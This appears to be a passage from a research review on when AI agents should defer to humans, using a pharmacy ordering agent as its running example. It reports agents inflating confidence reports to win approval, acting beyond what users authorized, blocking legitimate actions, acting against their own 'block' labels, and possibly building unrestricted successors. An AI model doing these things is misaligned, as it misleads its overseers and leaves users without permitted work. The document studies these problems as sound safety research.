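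No signal works best everywhere, so a developer has to test them on the job in question. Danesh and colleagues offer a way to do so before any unfamiliar case arrives. They train a weaker copy of the agent on a limited number of training tasks, then test it on the full range of those tasks, with the original agent as the helper. The pharmacy could adapt this by training an agent on records that leave out one class of drugs and seeing which signal best identifies orders from that class. The test is useful only to the extent that the gap the developer creates resembles the ones that turn up later.

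### How well a language model's confidence tracks its success

A model's confidence can be useful in two ways. It is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct. It discriminates well if right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. In Plaut's example, a model that gives every right answer 90% confidence and every wrong answer 80% is badly calibrated but discriminates perfectly. A developer could catch all its errors with a cutoff of 85%.

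In a 2025 study, Plaut and two colleagues tested 15 language models on five sets of multiple-choice questions, using the probability of each model's top answer as its confidence. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were well calibrated, but models with further training for chat were not, and the more capable chat models were no better calibrated than the others. In both groups, the top probability still helped predict whether the answer was right, especially in more capable models. The researchers conclude that chat training distorts the information about uncertainty without erasing it.

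A developer with enough past cases can therefore correct distorted confidence. If the pharmacy's agent is right 85% of the time when its confidence is 99%, the developer can treat 99% as 85%. Like conformal prediction, this correction may not hold for new kinds of work. The study also used single questions with one right answer, whereas agents take many steps. If errors are independent, an agent that is 99% sure of each of 30 steps should be only about 74% sure of finishing without an error.

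Agents seem to be much too optimistic about whole tasks. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents for their probability of success before, during and after a task. All the results showed overconfidence, and some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted 77%. Estimates made before the task tended to distinguish success from failure better than reviews afterwards, even though the agents knew less, but the difference was not always significant. Early estimates are useful because they can still prevent a mistake. Asking the agent to look for bugs in the work gave the best calibration.

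*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) has the agent state its confidence at every step, and defines what the number should mean:

confidence at step t ≈ P(the task succeeds, given everything up to step t)

The target is the whole task because an agent can often take several good routes, so no single step is clearly right or wrong. The paper also warns that one overall score can overstate how perceptive an agent is. Suppose the pharmacy's agent always gives 95% for saline orders and 60% for drug shortages. Its scores would separate successes from failures well across all its work, even though it never noticed when a particular saline order was going wrong. A fair test compares successes and failures on equally hard tasks at the same stage.

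A separate program can also estimate the chance of success from a record of the agent's work. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) uses features such as how uncertain the agent was in its early steps and how its confidence changed. Its estimates were better than those of other methods, and the program worked in new domains without retraining. Retraining would require labelled runs, which take a lot of work to collect because someone has to let the agent finish each task and then judge the result.

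### The behavioral credibility trilemma

So far, the agent has had no reason to misreport its confidence. That changes if a high figure gets its actions approved and training rewards approval. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, prove that such an agent cannot have all three of these properties:

- helpfulness, meaning that it always chooses the action with the highest value for the task
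- calibration, meaning that it reports the true probability of success in every single case
- autonomy, meaning that it gets approval to act every time

The proof assumes that only the agent knows its true probability of success, that the overseer decides whether to approve an action based on the probability the agent reports, and that on some tasks even the best action's probability of success is below the approval threshold. On those tasks, a helpful agent chooses the best action. If it is also calibrated, it reports the true probability, which is too low for approval.

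Any two of the properties can still hold together. Suppose the pharmacy approves orders automatically at 95% confidence, and in a drug shortage the best substitute has an 80% chance of being right.

| Properties kept | What the agent does | Property lost |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and calibration | Proposes the substitute, reports 80% and waits for a pharmacist | Autonomy |
| Helpfulness and autonomy | Proposes the substitute, reports 95% and orders it | Calibration |
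| Calibration and autonomy | Makes a small, safe order that helps few patients, and truthfully reports 97% | Helpfulness |

The last pair also requires that a sufficiently safe action exists.

Which pair an agent ends up with depends on its rewards. In the model, an agent with true probability p that reports r loses w(r − p)² for miscalibration, where w is the weight on calibration, and gains a value v if the overseer approves. With an approval threshold of r₀, an agent below the threshold does better by overstating its confidence whenever

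v > w(r₀ − p)²

In the drug shortage, with w = 1, the penalty for reporting 95% instead of 80% is 0.15² = 0.0225. This is small compared with the penalty of 1 for being certain and wrong, so even a small reward for approval is enough to make overstating confidence worthwhile.

An overseer who knows the rewards can raise the threshold to compensate. If approval is worth 0.0025, the agent will overstate by up to five percentage points, so an overseer who wants a true probability of at least 90% should demand 95%. The reports are then sometimes false, but the overseer still approves the right actions. This stops working when approval is worth more than (1 − 0.90)² = 0.01, because some agents below the standard would claim 100%. For a true standard of 99%, the limit is only 0.0001, so the higher the standard a decision needs, the less approval can be worth before the correction fails. The correction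 also assumes that approval is worth the same on every task and that the agent doesn't switch to a safer action.

Checking reports against results is slow, and a pharmacy would never see enough shortages to do it. By Lovén and colleagues' formula, detecting an overstatement of ten percentage points with a 5% chance of error either way takes about 600 outcomes, and detecting one of five points takes about 2,400.

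Such checks can also miss the problem. An agent that is right 96% of the time overall could report 96% confidence for every order. Its reports would match its success rate and clear the 95% threshold, but nobody could tell from them which orders were risky. The proof therefore requires calibration in every case instead of on average.

The trilemma should not worry most designers much, because full autonomy here includes approval for tasks on which the agent ought to ask. Most designers should want an agent that is helpful and calibrated, even if it sometimes has to wait. The incentive to overstate is the more practical concern. Lovén and colleagues tested five predictions of their theory with open-weight language models in 540 configurations, and all five held. Even if a developer avoids rewarding approval directly, training that rewards finished tasks may reward it indirectly, since an agent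 that fails to get approval finishes fewer tasks.

Lovén and colleagues propose two solutions, both of which give up autonomy on hard tasks. The first is to enforce truthful reports from the agent and pass hard tasks to a competent person or system. The second is to have a separate model, called a critic, report the confidence, and to reward it only for accuracy. This reward gives the critic no incentive to overstate confidence, but the critic must estimate the agent's chances of success as well as the agent can. In an unfamiliar situation, a critic trained on the same data may be no more accurate than the agent.

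## What can be proved about agents that ask for help or hold back

Practical novelty detectors miss many unfamiliar situations. Theorists have worked out how safe an agent with a reliable detector could be, and how often it would still have to ask for help.

### Average error and the chance of survival

Most guarantees in learning theory limit an agent's regret, which is how much worse it does in total than some reference policy (a rule that gives an action for every situation). In a typical guarantee, regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average regret per step falls towards zero. The agent's total number of mistakes may still keep growing. If it makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 steps and 1,000 in a million, its error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, which counts as successful learning.

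That is a sensible standard when later successes can make up for early mistakes. But suppose each mistake has a 1% chance of causing irreparable harm (a "catastrophe" in the theorems). The agent then has a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps without a catastrophe, and a 0.004% chance of getting through a million.

The chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is a product:

chance over T steps = μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

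Here μ₁ is the chance of getting through the first step safely, μ₂ the chance of getting through the second if the first went well, and so on. An agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps, because 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. To have a 99% chance, it would need to be 99.999% safe at every step.

### A mentor and a measure of similarity

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) makes this product the agent's objective. At each step, the agent receives an input, a list of numbers describing its situation. It then either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The mentor follows a fixed policy, which need not be the best possible. The agent never learns how risky an action was, because in real life people see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

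Regret is now a difference between two chances of survival:

regret = mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe − agent's chance

If a pharmacist who made every decision would have a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent has a 96% chance, the regret is three percentage points. The aim is for both the total regret, not just the average, and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as the number of steps grows.

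The agent also needs some way to learn from one answer about other situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that what was safe in one situation is probably safe in a similar one, which they call local generalization. If x is the present situation and x′ an earlier one, then

|μ(x, mentor's action in x) − μ(x, mentor's action in x′)| ≤ s × distance between x and x′

The constant s measures how quickly old advice becomes unreliable. If s is 0.5 and the two situations are 0.02 apart, copying the pharmacist's earlier answer lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most one percentage point.

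### Why a few questions may not be enough

These assumptions alone do not guarantee safety. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent asks for help on a share of steps that shrinks toward zero, then in the worst case its regret approaches 1, the maximum, and it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would.

The proof uses an environment in which each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky. The safe action varies from section to section without any pattern, so an agent that asks about one section learns nothing about the rest.

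Suppose the agent meets a million situations spread over 10,000 sections and asks 1,000 questions. It learns the safe action in at most 1,000 sections and has to guess in the others, so it is wrong about 450,000 times. With s = 1, a wrong guess adds a risk of 0.0025% on average, but 450,000 wrong guesses leave the agent with about a 0.001% chance of survival.

The example shows that a perfect mentor and a valid measure of similarity are not enough when the mentor's decisions have no pattern. It is contrived, though, because a person could not learn a pharmacist's rule either if the decision flipped thousands of times as the dose increased.

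### Mentors whose rule can be learned

The main positive theorem covers mentors whose policy belongs to a known, learnable set. One measure of learnability is VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the set contains a policy matching each possible pattern of answers. For example, the set of all policies of the form "refuse any dose above a certain limit" has VC dimension 1. For any single dose, one such policy allows it and another refuses it, but for any two doses, no such policy refuses the smaller and allows the larger.

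Plaut and colleagues prove that regret and the rate of asking can both approach zero if the set has finite VC dimension and the situations are not too concentrated in a few spots. If an adversary can choose the situations freely, the set must have finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition. The set of dose limits does not meet it when doses can take any value in a range.

The algorithm combines a standard learning method called Hedge with a check for unfamiliarity:

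1. The agent keeps a weight for each rule that the mentor might be following.
2. On a random share of steps, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every rule that would have answered differently.
3. On other steps, it picks a rule at random, favouring those with high weights, and notes the action that the rule proposes.
4. Before acting, it looks for a similar past case in which the mentor chose the same action. If there is none, it asks, and stores the answer for later.

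If the pharmacy's agent proposes approving a substitute drug, it has to find a similar case in which the pharmacist approved one. A nearly identical case in which the pharmacist refused does not count.

The weights limit the number of mistakes, and the check limits the harm each mistake can do. The table shows how the bounds scale when a single number describes each situation. It leaves out constants and logarithms, so only the trends are meaningful.

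| Planned steps | Largest distance to a past case | Mistakes | Added chance of catastrophe | Steps spent asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 10% | 32% |
| 1 million | 0.0001 | 100 | 1% | 10% |
| 1 billion | 0.000001 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 3% |

A longer job carries less total risk because the algorithm's settings depend on the planned number of steps. With more steps planned, the agent demands closer precedents and asks more questions in all. Risk still builds up during any one job.

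### A safe mentor, a perfect measure and a great deal of computing

The guarantee depends on how safe the mentor is. If a pharmacist making every decision would have a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe, an agent with no regret also has a 37% chance. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no mentor is almost always safe. The guarantee also requires the mentor's policy to stay fixed, but a busy pharmacist may answer the same question differently on different days.

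Some theorists let the agent correct experts' answers instead of only copying them. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) proves a regret bound for an agent that learns how to make these corrections while it is still learning which answers are worth requesting. This helps when experts err in a consistent way. But the agent can discover that an expert is wrong only if it has other evidence of what is right, and when harm is irreparable, that evidence may arrive too late.

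The similarity measure is a harder requirement to meet. The agent needs exact distances to past cases, which amounts to having a perfect novelty detector. It does not need to know s or understand why two situations are alike. But if the measure overlooks a doubled tablet strength, for example, the proof no longer applies. Without the assumption of exact distances, a single mistake could be fatal, and Plaut and colleagues show that even a learnable mentor is not enough.

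Computation is a further obstacle. The algorithm approximates the full set of rules with a finite list and updates the weight of every rule on it. For a VC dimension of 10 and the million-step settings in the table, the theorem allows for a list of about 10⁵⁶ rules.

### Doing the job as well as avoiding disaster

The agent's only goal in that model is to avoid catastrophe, so the theorem does not show that the agent would do anything useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) adds a reward for doing the job well and lets each action affect which situations come next.

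Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a problem called Heaven or Hell. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing distinguishes them beforehand, so an agent that can learn only by trying has to guess. Some earlier research avoids this difficulty by comparing the agent with the best that anyone could do from wherever the agent has ended up. An agent in Hell does perfectly by that standard, since every action there is equally bad. Plaut and colleagues instead run the mentor and the agent separately from the same start and compare their total rewards, so an agent in Hell keeps falling further behind a mentor in Heaven.

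Under much the same conditions as before, they prove that even by this stricter standard, an agent can do almost as well as its mentor on average while asking for help on a share of steps that shrinks toward zero. To their knowledge, this is the first such guarantee for environments with both irreversible actions and infinitely many possible situations. In earlier results with finitely many situations, the agent could eventually ask about every one.

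The same algorithm achieves this. It observes only the mentor's answers, never risks or rewards, so its safety guarantee holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization. One can therefore define catastrophe, roughly, as reaching situations that the mentor would not have reached. An agent that avoids such situations stays where the mentor would be and mostly acts as the mentor would, so it earns nearly as much reward as the mentor.

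However, the rate of asking may fall very slowly. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on the share of steps spent asking shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), apart from factors that do not depend on T. With one number, a job has to be 16 times as long to halve the bound. With ten, it has to be about 4 million times as long, because the agent has to collect precedents throughout a ten-dimensional space. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest starting the agent with existing data, which the pharmacy could supply from its records of past decisions.

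### When there is nobody to ask

An agent may have no one to ask for help. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies an agent that can only commit or abstain. Committing means following a policy that works in familiar situations. It earns at most 1 and can lose any amount. Abstaining always earns 0. The agent knows one central situation in which committing is better than abstaining, and it measures unfamiliarity as the distance from that situation. The reward for committing can change by at most s for each unit of distance.

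The first proof shows that caution is necessary. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that commits on its first step whatever the situation can have infinite expected regret. Standard algorithms that begin by trying every action once behave this way.

But caution cannot help if every situation is far from experience. Suppose a job has 1,000 steps, every situation is 1,000 units from the centre, and s is 1. In one possible world, committing earns 1 everywhere, so an agent that never tries forgoes 1,000. In another, committing earns 1 at the centre and one point less for each unit of distance, so a single attempt 1,000 units out loses 999. The agent knows only the centre, where the two worlds look identical. If it considers them equally likely, it loses about 500 on average if it tries even once, and 500 if it never tries. A longer job does not help if the situations are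 correspondingly further away. To learn safely, the agent would need some moderately unfamiliar situations, in which a bad result would be bearable.

Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm for situations that come from one fixed distribution. It draws a trusted region around the centre and always abstains outside it. The region's radius is the natural logarithm of the number of steps, about 7 for 1,000 steps and 14 for a million. The algorithm divides the region into small cells and commits in each cell until the results there show that committing does harm. Its average regret falls to zero, although slowly if many situations lie outside the region.

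An agent that learns this way has to take some losses. With s = 1, a single attempt in a million-step job could lose the agent nearly 14 points. That is small beside a possible gain of a million, but it would matter a great deal if the loss were a patient's life. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is absolutely irreparable, because a long enough job could always make up for it. The theorem is therefore better suited to an agent that risks the pharmacy's money than to one that risks patients' health.

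It also requires a default that is always safe, and doing nothing is not safe when a vital drug is running out. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) assumes instead that the agent starts with a cautious policy known to be safe. A developer can train such a policy on existing data by penalising the agent for leaving the situations the data covers. For the pharmacy, such a policy might be to keep a minimum stock from established suppliers. But that default could fail in a drug's first shortage, when no established supplier can deliver.

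### Pessimistic agents

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that, unlike those discussed so far, does not rely on a measure of distance. The agent considers many world-models, each a complete hypothesis about how the world responds to its actions and what reward follows, and updates their probabilities as evidence comes in. It selects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a set threshold β, then chooses the policy with the best worst case among them.

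Suppose a supplier's tablets arrive with a new label. The agent gives a 70% probability to a model in which only the label's design has changed, 26% to one in which the tablets are twice as strong, and 4% to various others. Reordering the tablets is worth 0.9 in the first model and 0.1 in the second, while using a more expensive supplier is worth 0.6 in both. If β is 60%, the agent considers only the first model and reorders the tablets. If β is 95%, it considers both models and switches to the more expensive supplier.

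A mentor prevents this caution from stopping all progress. At each step, the agent draws one world-model and one guess about the mentor's policy from its beliefs, and calculates how well that policy would do in that world. The agent lets the mentor choose the action if the result beats the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, or if that worst case is zero, the lowest possible value.

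Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. They also prove that if β is high enough, the agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, so such an event will happen only if the mentor causes it first. This holds for any event that a computer could recognise within a set amount of time and memory, even if the designers never thought of it.

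The proof constructs a second world-model that matches the true one exactly until the event happens, then gives zero reward forever. Until the event happens, observations fit both models equally well, so the second never becomes less probable relative to the true one. If β is high enough to include the second model, the worst-case reward for causing the event is zero, so the agent chooses something else or defers.

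How high β has to be depends on the agent's initial beliefs. The probability that the guarantee fails is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the initial probability of the true model and c is the twin's probability as a fraction of w. If w is 1% and c is one in a thousand, limiting the failure probability to 1% requires a β of 99.99999%. The agent then has to allow for nearly every model it can imagine. A long period of observing the mentor first could raise w and make the requirement less extreme.

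In a post with the same title on the AI Alignment Forum, the paper's first author, writing as michaelcohen (2020), questions how useful the agent would be if β were high enough for people to be confident that it was safe. It might never become much better than the mentor. Rohin Shah comments that the agent might end up always deferring. Exact calculation is also feasible only for very simple sets of models.

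The guarantee also allows the agent to behave differently from its mentor. Cohen and Hutter consider a mentor who chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads earns twice the reward. However high β is, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run. The mentor has often made each choice, but would be unlikely to produce the agent's overall pattern. An agent that checks each action separately for precedent may therefore still drift from its mentor's behavior, as when the pharmacy's agent trimmed an order by 2% every week. The theorem would rule out the agent being the first to cross a particular limit only if β were high enough for that event too.

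### Golden handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get a similar guarantee in a simpler way. The agent's real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its initial beliefs allow for a reward of −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, it believes it has little more to gain and a great deal to lose, like an employee whose generous pay makes leaving unattractive. Ordinary averaging then makes it avoid anything that might bring a reward of −L, without a special worst-case rule.

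The agent hands over to a mentor whenever its expected value drops to −1 or below. If there is a probability q that the reward will be −L from now on, and everything else is as good as possible, the expected value is

1 − (L + 1)q

This reaches −1 when q = 2/(L + 1). With L = 99, the mentor takes over at a 2% chance of disaster, and with L = 999, at 0.2%. The mentor keeps control one step at a time until the agent's expected value recovers.

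Mentors also take control for periods that start at random, so that the agent can learn from strategies it would not have tried. A period starts at step t with probability t^(−1/3), and the periods slowly lengthen. If the agent plans about ten steps ahead, these rules leave mentors in control roughly 56% of the time around step 1,000, 19% around step 1 million and 3% around step 1 billion. Handovers for safety add only a limited number of steps, however long the agent runs.

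Ebtekar and Cohen prove a bound on the agent's regret relative to its best mentor. Over T steps, the number of steps on which the agent falls noticeably short of that mentor grows more slowly than T^(2/3+ε), for any positive ε. If the number were exactly T^(2/3), it would be 100 of the first 1,000 steps, or 10%, and 10,000 of the first million, or 1%. Cohen and Hutter had proved only that their agent eventually catches up, without giving a rate.

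The safety theorem concerns simple unprecedented events. An event is simple if a short computer program can recognise it. If K is the length in bits of the shortest such program, and

L ≥ 2^(K + C)

for a certain constant C, then the agent's own policy never causes the event before a mentor does. The reason resembles Cohen and Hutter's twin. The agent's beliefs cover every environment that a computer could simulate, and give more weight to those with shorter programs. One of them behaves normally until the event occurs and then pays −L forever. The simpler the event, the more weight this environment has, and experience cannot rule it out in advance.

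The mentor only has to avoid causing danger, not recognise it. Suppose no pharmacist has ever deleted the pharmacy's order log. If L is large enough, the agent will not be the first to delete it, even if nobody told it that the log matters.

L must be very large, though. A program of 100 bits, about as long as a dozen typed characters, needs an L of at least 2¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10³⁰, even if C is zero. A program that could recognise "a patient received the wrong drug" would be far longer. A large L also weakens the guarantee of good performance, because the bound on the sum of the squared shortfalls includes the term 6(L + 1)²T^(2/3). Even with L at only 999, this term exceeds the largest possible sum until T reaches about 2 × 10²⁰, so the bound is uninformative before then. The agent might do much better than the bound, but the two theorems together do not show that it can be both safe and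 useful within a realistic time.

Being unprecedented is also a crude sign of danger. The definition covers the first order from an excellent new supplier as well as the first deletion of the log. It even covers reaching a round-numbered step such as 1,048,576, a power of two, because an instruction to stop there takes few bits to write. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent cannot reach good outcomes beyond its mentors' abilities.

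They also discuss other limits. No computer can run the agent exactly, although they hope that neural networks can approximate it. A mentor who takes over inherits whatever situation the agent has created and may have no safe action left. The agent might also build a successor without its restrictions, and a mentor who took control of the original might be unable to stop the successor.

### Caution learned from experience

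A simpler version of the same idea runs on ordinary computers. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) trained agents to identify handwritten digits. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong answer 0. An eleventh action always earned 0.25, so it worked like asking for help, but nobody told the agents what it meant.

The researchers trained 2,000 neural networks to predict the rewards. The networks' predictions were similar for familiar digits and for the eleventh action, but often differed for the ten answers when the image showed something else. The most cautious agent repeatedly drew 20 networks at random and improved its policy against whichever predicted the worst result. An ordinary agent used a single network. Both agents then saw new images, one at a time.

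| Images | Ordinary agent asked for help | Most cautious agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| New handwritten digits | Almost never | 2% |
| Clothing | Under 2% | 89% |
| Letters | About 1% | 68% |

The letters that the cautious agent did not ask about usually resembled digits, as "o" resembles 0. In another version, help was sometimes unavailable and trying to get it was the worst possible choice. The cautious agents then never asked, and chose answers that would lead to smaller losses if wrong. In a simple driving game, obstacles had previously appeared only in the ditches. When they appeared on the road, cautious agents slowed down, while the others almost always drove at full speed.

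This caution depended on how the agents applied it and how much they had learned. When the most cautious agent used a single policy for all the clothing images, it asked for help only 29% of the time, because the algorithm searched for networks that were pessimistic about the whole collection rather than about one image. When the researchers added noise to the rewards and trained on only 1% of the digits, greater pessimism did not make the agents ask for help more often. An agent needs ordinary experience to recognise a safe option, and these networks had not seen enough to learn that the eleventh action, asking for help, was reliable.

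Mohammedalamen and colleagues do not prove that their agents avoid catastrophe. Their method assumes that the agent knows how its actions affect the world and is uncertain only about rewards. It also works only if the networks disagree in unfamiliar situations, and disagreement was a poor signal in CoinRun.

### What carries over to language-model agents

No current language-model agent satisfies the conditions of the positive theorems. Developers cannot list the rules that a pharmacist might be following, and they cannot reliably measure the distance between the situations an agent encounters. The agent also cannot calculate probabilities for every possible world. So a company whose agent asks for help cannot cite these theorems as proof that the agent is safe.

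The impossibility results apply to any algorithm, including one built on a language model, but they describe worst cases in which the agent has no relevant knowledge. A model that has read about insulin is in a better position than an agent choosing blindly between Heaven and Hell. That advantage mostly disappears when the fact that determines the right choice is neither in the model's training data nor in any file it can read.

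The product objective applies regardless of how an agent works, and it matters most for widely used agents. An agent that is 99.9999% safe at each step has a 99.9% chance of completing 1,000 steps without causing a catastrophe. If 1,000 pharmacies each run a copy for 1,000 steps, and every step carries the same risk, the chance that no copy causes a catastrophe is 37%. A developer should therefore set the permitted risk per action according to the total number of actions that all copies will take. One pharmacy's clean record over 1,000 steps is weak evidence that the agent meets that standard.

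The mentor algorithm also suggests a safeguard. A pharmacy could store its pharmacists' past decisions and let the agent act alone only when a pharmacist chose the same action in a similar case. A separate program could enforce this by holding back any other action until a person answers. The language model would not have to notice its own uncertainty, but the safeguard would still need a way to tell which cases are similar. A sensible starting rule for drug orders would require an exact match on the drug, strength and form, and allow small differences only in quantity.

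## Whether current models ask at the right moments

The guarantees from learning theory do not cover today's language-model agents, so only experiments can show whether these agents ask at the right moments. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 seem to disagree. Agents that carried out tasks often did things their users had not authorized and seldom asked first. Models that only reviewed proposed actions blocked almost all the unsafe ones, but also more than a quarter of the legitimate ones. Several of the same models, or closely related ones, appear in both groups of experiments, so much of the difference must come from how researchers ran the tests.

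### Changing one feature at a time

Pochampally ran ten models from five families on the 156 short scenarios of DelegationBench. A model sees an instruction, some context and one proposed action, and chooses to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Most of the scenarios form 48 matched pairs that should differ in a single feature. In one pair, the action is either moving a thumbnail to the trash or permanently deleting it, so only reversibility changes. Each model answered every scenario five times, so comparing the two scenarios in a pair shows how much the feature changes how often the model acts.

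| Feature | What changes within a pair | Change in how often models acted (points) | Change in the annotators' majority label (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The user did not ask for this action | −78 to −100 | −8 |
| Reversibility | Nobody can undo the action | −17 to −63 | −10 |
| Stakes | A mistake costs more | 0 to −65 | −10 |
| Visibility | Other people will see the result | +2 to −17 | 0 |

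Scope had by far the most consistent effect. In one pair of scenarios, the proposed action moves a meeting to 3 PM, and the user has either requested the move or only asked the agent to review tomorrow's calendar for conflicts and report back. Every model chose to act when the user had requested the move, but not when the user had asked only for a review. A majority of the three student annotators would still have let the agent move the meeting after being asked only for a review. The majority took the same view in 8 of the 12 scenarios where the action went beyond the request.

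The annotators' other figures are less informative. A majority let the agent act in only 10% of the low-stakes scenarios, so that rate could hardly fall when the stakes rose. A majority let it act in every visibility scenario, regardless of who would see the result.

The models' reactions to stakes and reversibility are also uncertain, because 13 of those 24 pairs changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. When Pochampally left these pairs out, the effect of higher stakes on GPT-5.6 Sol shrank from 42 points to 12, while the effect on Claude Opus 4.8 grew from 65 to 100. The test also uses only three families of similar scenarios for each feature. It shows clearly that models react to what the user asked for, but it cannot show how strongly they react to stakes in general.

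Another 24 scenarios tested the effects of risky-sounding words and real consequences separately. For instance, they paired both "permanently delete" and "remove" with a disposable cache file and with a thesis. On average, changing the words shifted how often models acted by 1 to 10 percentage points, while changing the consequences shifted it by 1 to 94. Single alarming words therefore had little effect, although in AgentBoundary, whole descriptions written to sound alarming made models less likely to carry out permitted tasks.

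### Why agreement with people can mislead

The models chose the annotators' majority label in 51–73% of cases. Always acting would have scored 46%, and always asking for permission 48%. All but one model erred more often by acting than by holding back. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite acted in 20% of the cases where the annotators would not, the lowest rate, and GPT-OSS-20B in 59%, the highest. Rates of needlessly holding back varied much less, from 19% to 29%.

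To test whether a high score requires good judgment, Pochampally looked at the scenarios and then wrote a crude rule. It asks for information if the text contains one of 15 phrases that suggest a missing fact. If not, it asks for permission when one of 14 risk words appears outside the instruction, and otherwise it acts. The rule matched the annotators 69% of the time, more often than eight of the ten models. But its decision changed as intended in only 9 of the 48 pairs, compared with 22 to 34 for the models. Similarly, a pharmacy agent that asked whenever an order contained the word "morphine" could agree with pharmacists about most orders without checking the quantity.

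The annotators' own votes moved in the intended direction in only 20 of the 48 pairs, fewer than for any of the models, so a model that reacts to more pairs does not necessarily make better decisions. Three votes per scenario are a coarse measure, but the result suggests that some of the changes the models reacted to did not matter much to people.

The wording of the question also affects the score. Pochampally gave the models 48 scenarios in five equivalent formats, including a shorter menu, a version phrased as a policy and an open question. Changing the format shifted how often Claude Opus 4.8 acted by at most 4.2 points, but shifted GPT-OSS-20B's rate by up to 52.5 points. A single figure for how often GPT-OSS-20B asks therefore depends as much on the questionnaire as on the model. Varying the order of the options brought every model's answers closer to the annotators' votes and takes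 almost no extra effort.

### Judging an action and taking one

A model that judges a proposal may behave differently when it has to do the work. Pochampally turned the same 48 scenarios into tasks with 15 simulated tools. The models could question the user at any point, but they no longer saw a proposed action. All ten asked for permission less often, including these five:

| Model | Asked when judging | Asked when acting |
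|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 47.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.2% | 15.8% |

Little of the drop can have come from the models finding safer actions that needed no permission. When the models acted, they almost always used the same tool as the original proposal, and two reviewers judged 94% and 96% of such calls equivalent to it. A likelier cause is that the menu in the judging test listed asking for permission as an option, whereas the task instructions never mentioned permission. But the two settings differ in several ways, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

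*From Evidence to Action* (2026) found a larger gap on 100 matched cases. When given all the evidence, agents correctly judged whether an action was permitted 95–99% of the time. When they had to gather the evidence and carry out the action themselves, they scored 28–52%. Some of that gap must come from the extra work, since an agent that can judge permission correctly may still fail to find a document.

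Evidence also suggests that judging and acting are partly separate inside a model. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) reports cases in three kinds of model where the model labelled an action as one to block but still preferred to take it. When the researchers altered the internal activity that controlled those labels, the labels changed a great deal but the preferred actions changed much less.

Agents seem to carry out a decision once they have stated it. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) reports a mismatch of only 0.7–1.8% between an agent's explicitly marked decision and its next action. The measured mismatch was 22–26% when software extracted the decision from free text, mostly because the software misread it. A developer could therefore have an agent write "act" or "ask" before every action with consequences. No one has tested whether this would close the gap in DelegationBench,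 and the agent could still write "act" when it should ask.

Agents often ask for more than approval. Pochampally answered 227 of their questions with "Yes, go ahead with that action." A plain yes could settle 120 of them, and the agent took the action in 117 of those cases. The other 107 questions offered alternatives, asked about timing, or combined a request for permission with a request for a missing fact, and a yes worked less well for these. Only a third of the agents that asked about timing went ahead. An interface with only an approve button would handle nearly half of these questions badly.

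### What explicit rules change

Despite these failures, three of the models almost always followed explicit rules about permission. Pochampally tested them on 96 cases where a written policy settled the answer. For example, one policy let the agent reschedule a meeting if every attendee was an employee, unless the meeting was in a protected time slot. Averaged over the cases that called for acting and those that called for asking, the models were right 97.3–100% of the time, and they never attempted a forbidden action. They were also right at all 17 decision points adapted from a test of retail customer service.

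The models can apply a rule when it is clear. They go wrong, or at least differ from the annotators, when the instruction doesn't make clear whether they may act, and in those cases the annotators often disagree with one another too. Some of the apparent errors in the other results are therefore disagreements about a rule that nobody wrote down. A pharmacy that wants its agent to ask before changing any order by more than 20% can probably fix the problem by stating that rule in the agent's instructions.

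A written rule helps only in situations its author foresaw, though, so it may not cover the first shortage of a drug. The test cases also supplied every fact the policy depended on. A deployed agent would have to find out for itself, for example, whether every attendee is an employee, and *From Evidence to Action* suggests that many errors arise in establishing such facts.

Even a vague instruction can help an agent stop at the right moment. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 risky tasks with simulated tools. In one task, the user wants to send an entire Bitcoin balance to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. An agent with the standard instructions sent the money to the first address. An agent told it could quit recognized the ambiguity but still sent the money. A third agent, told to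 quit if it needed more information to act safely, stopped to find out which address the user meant.

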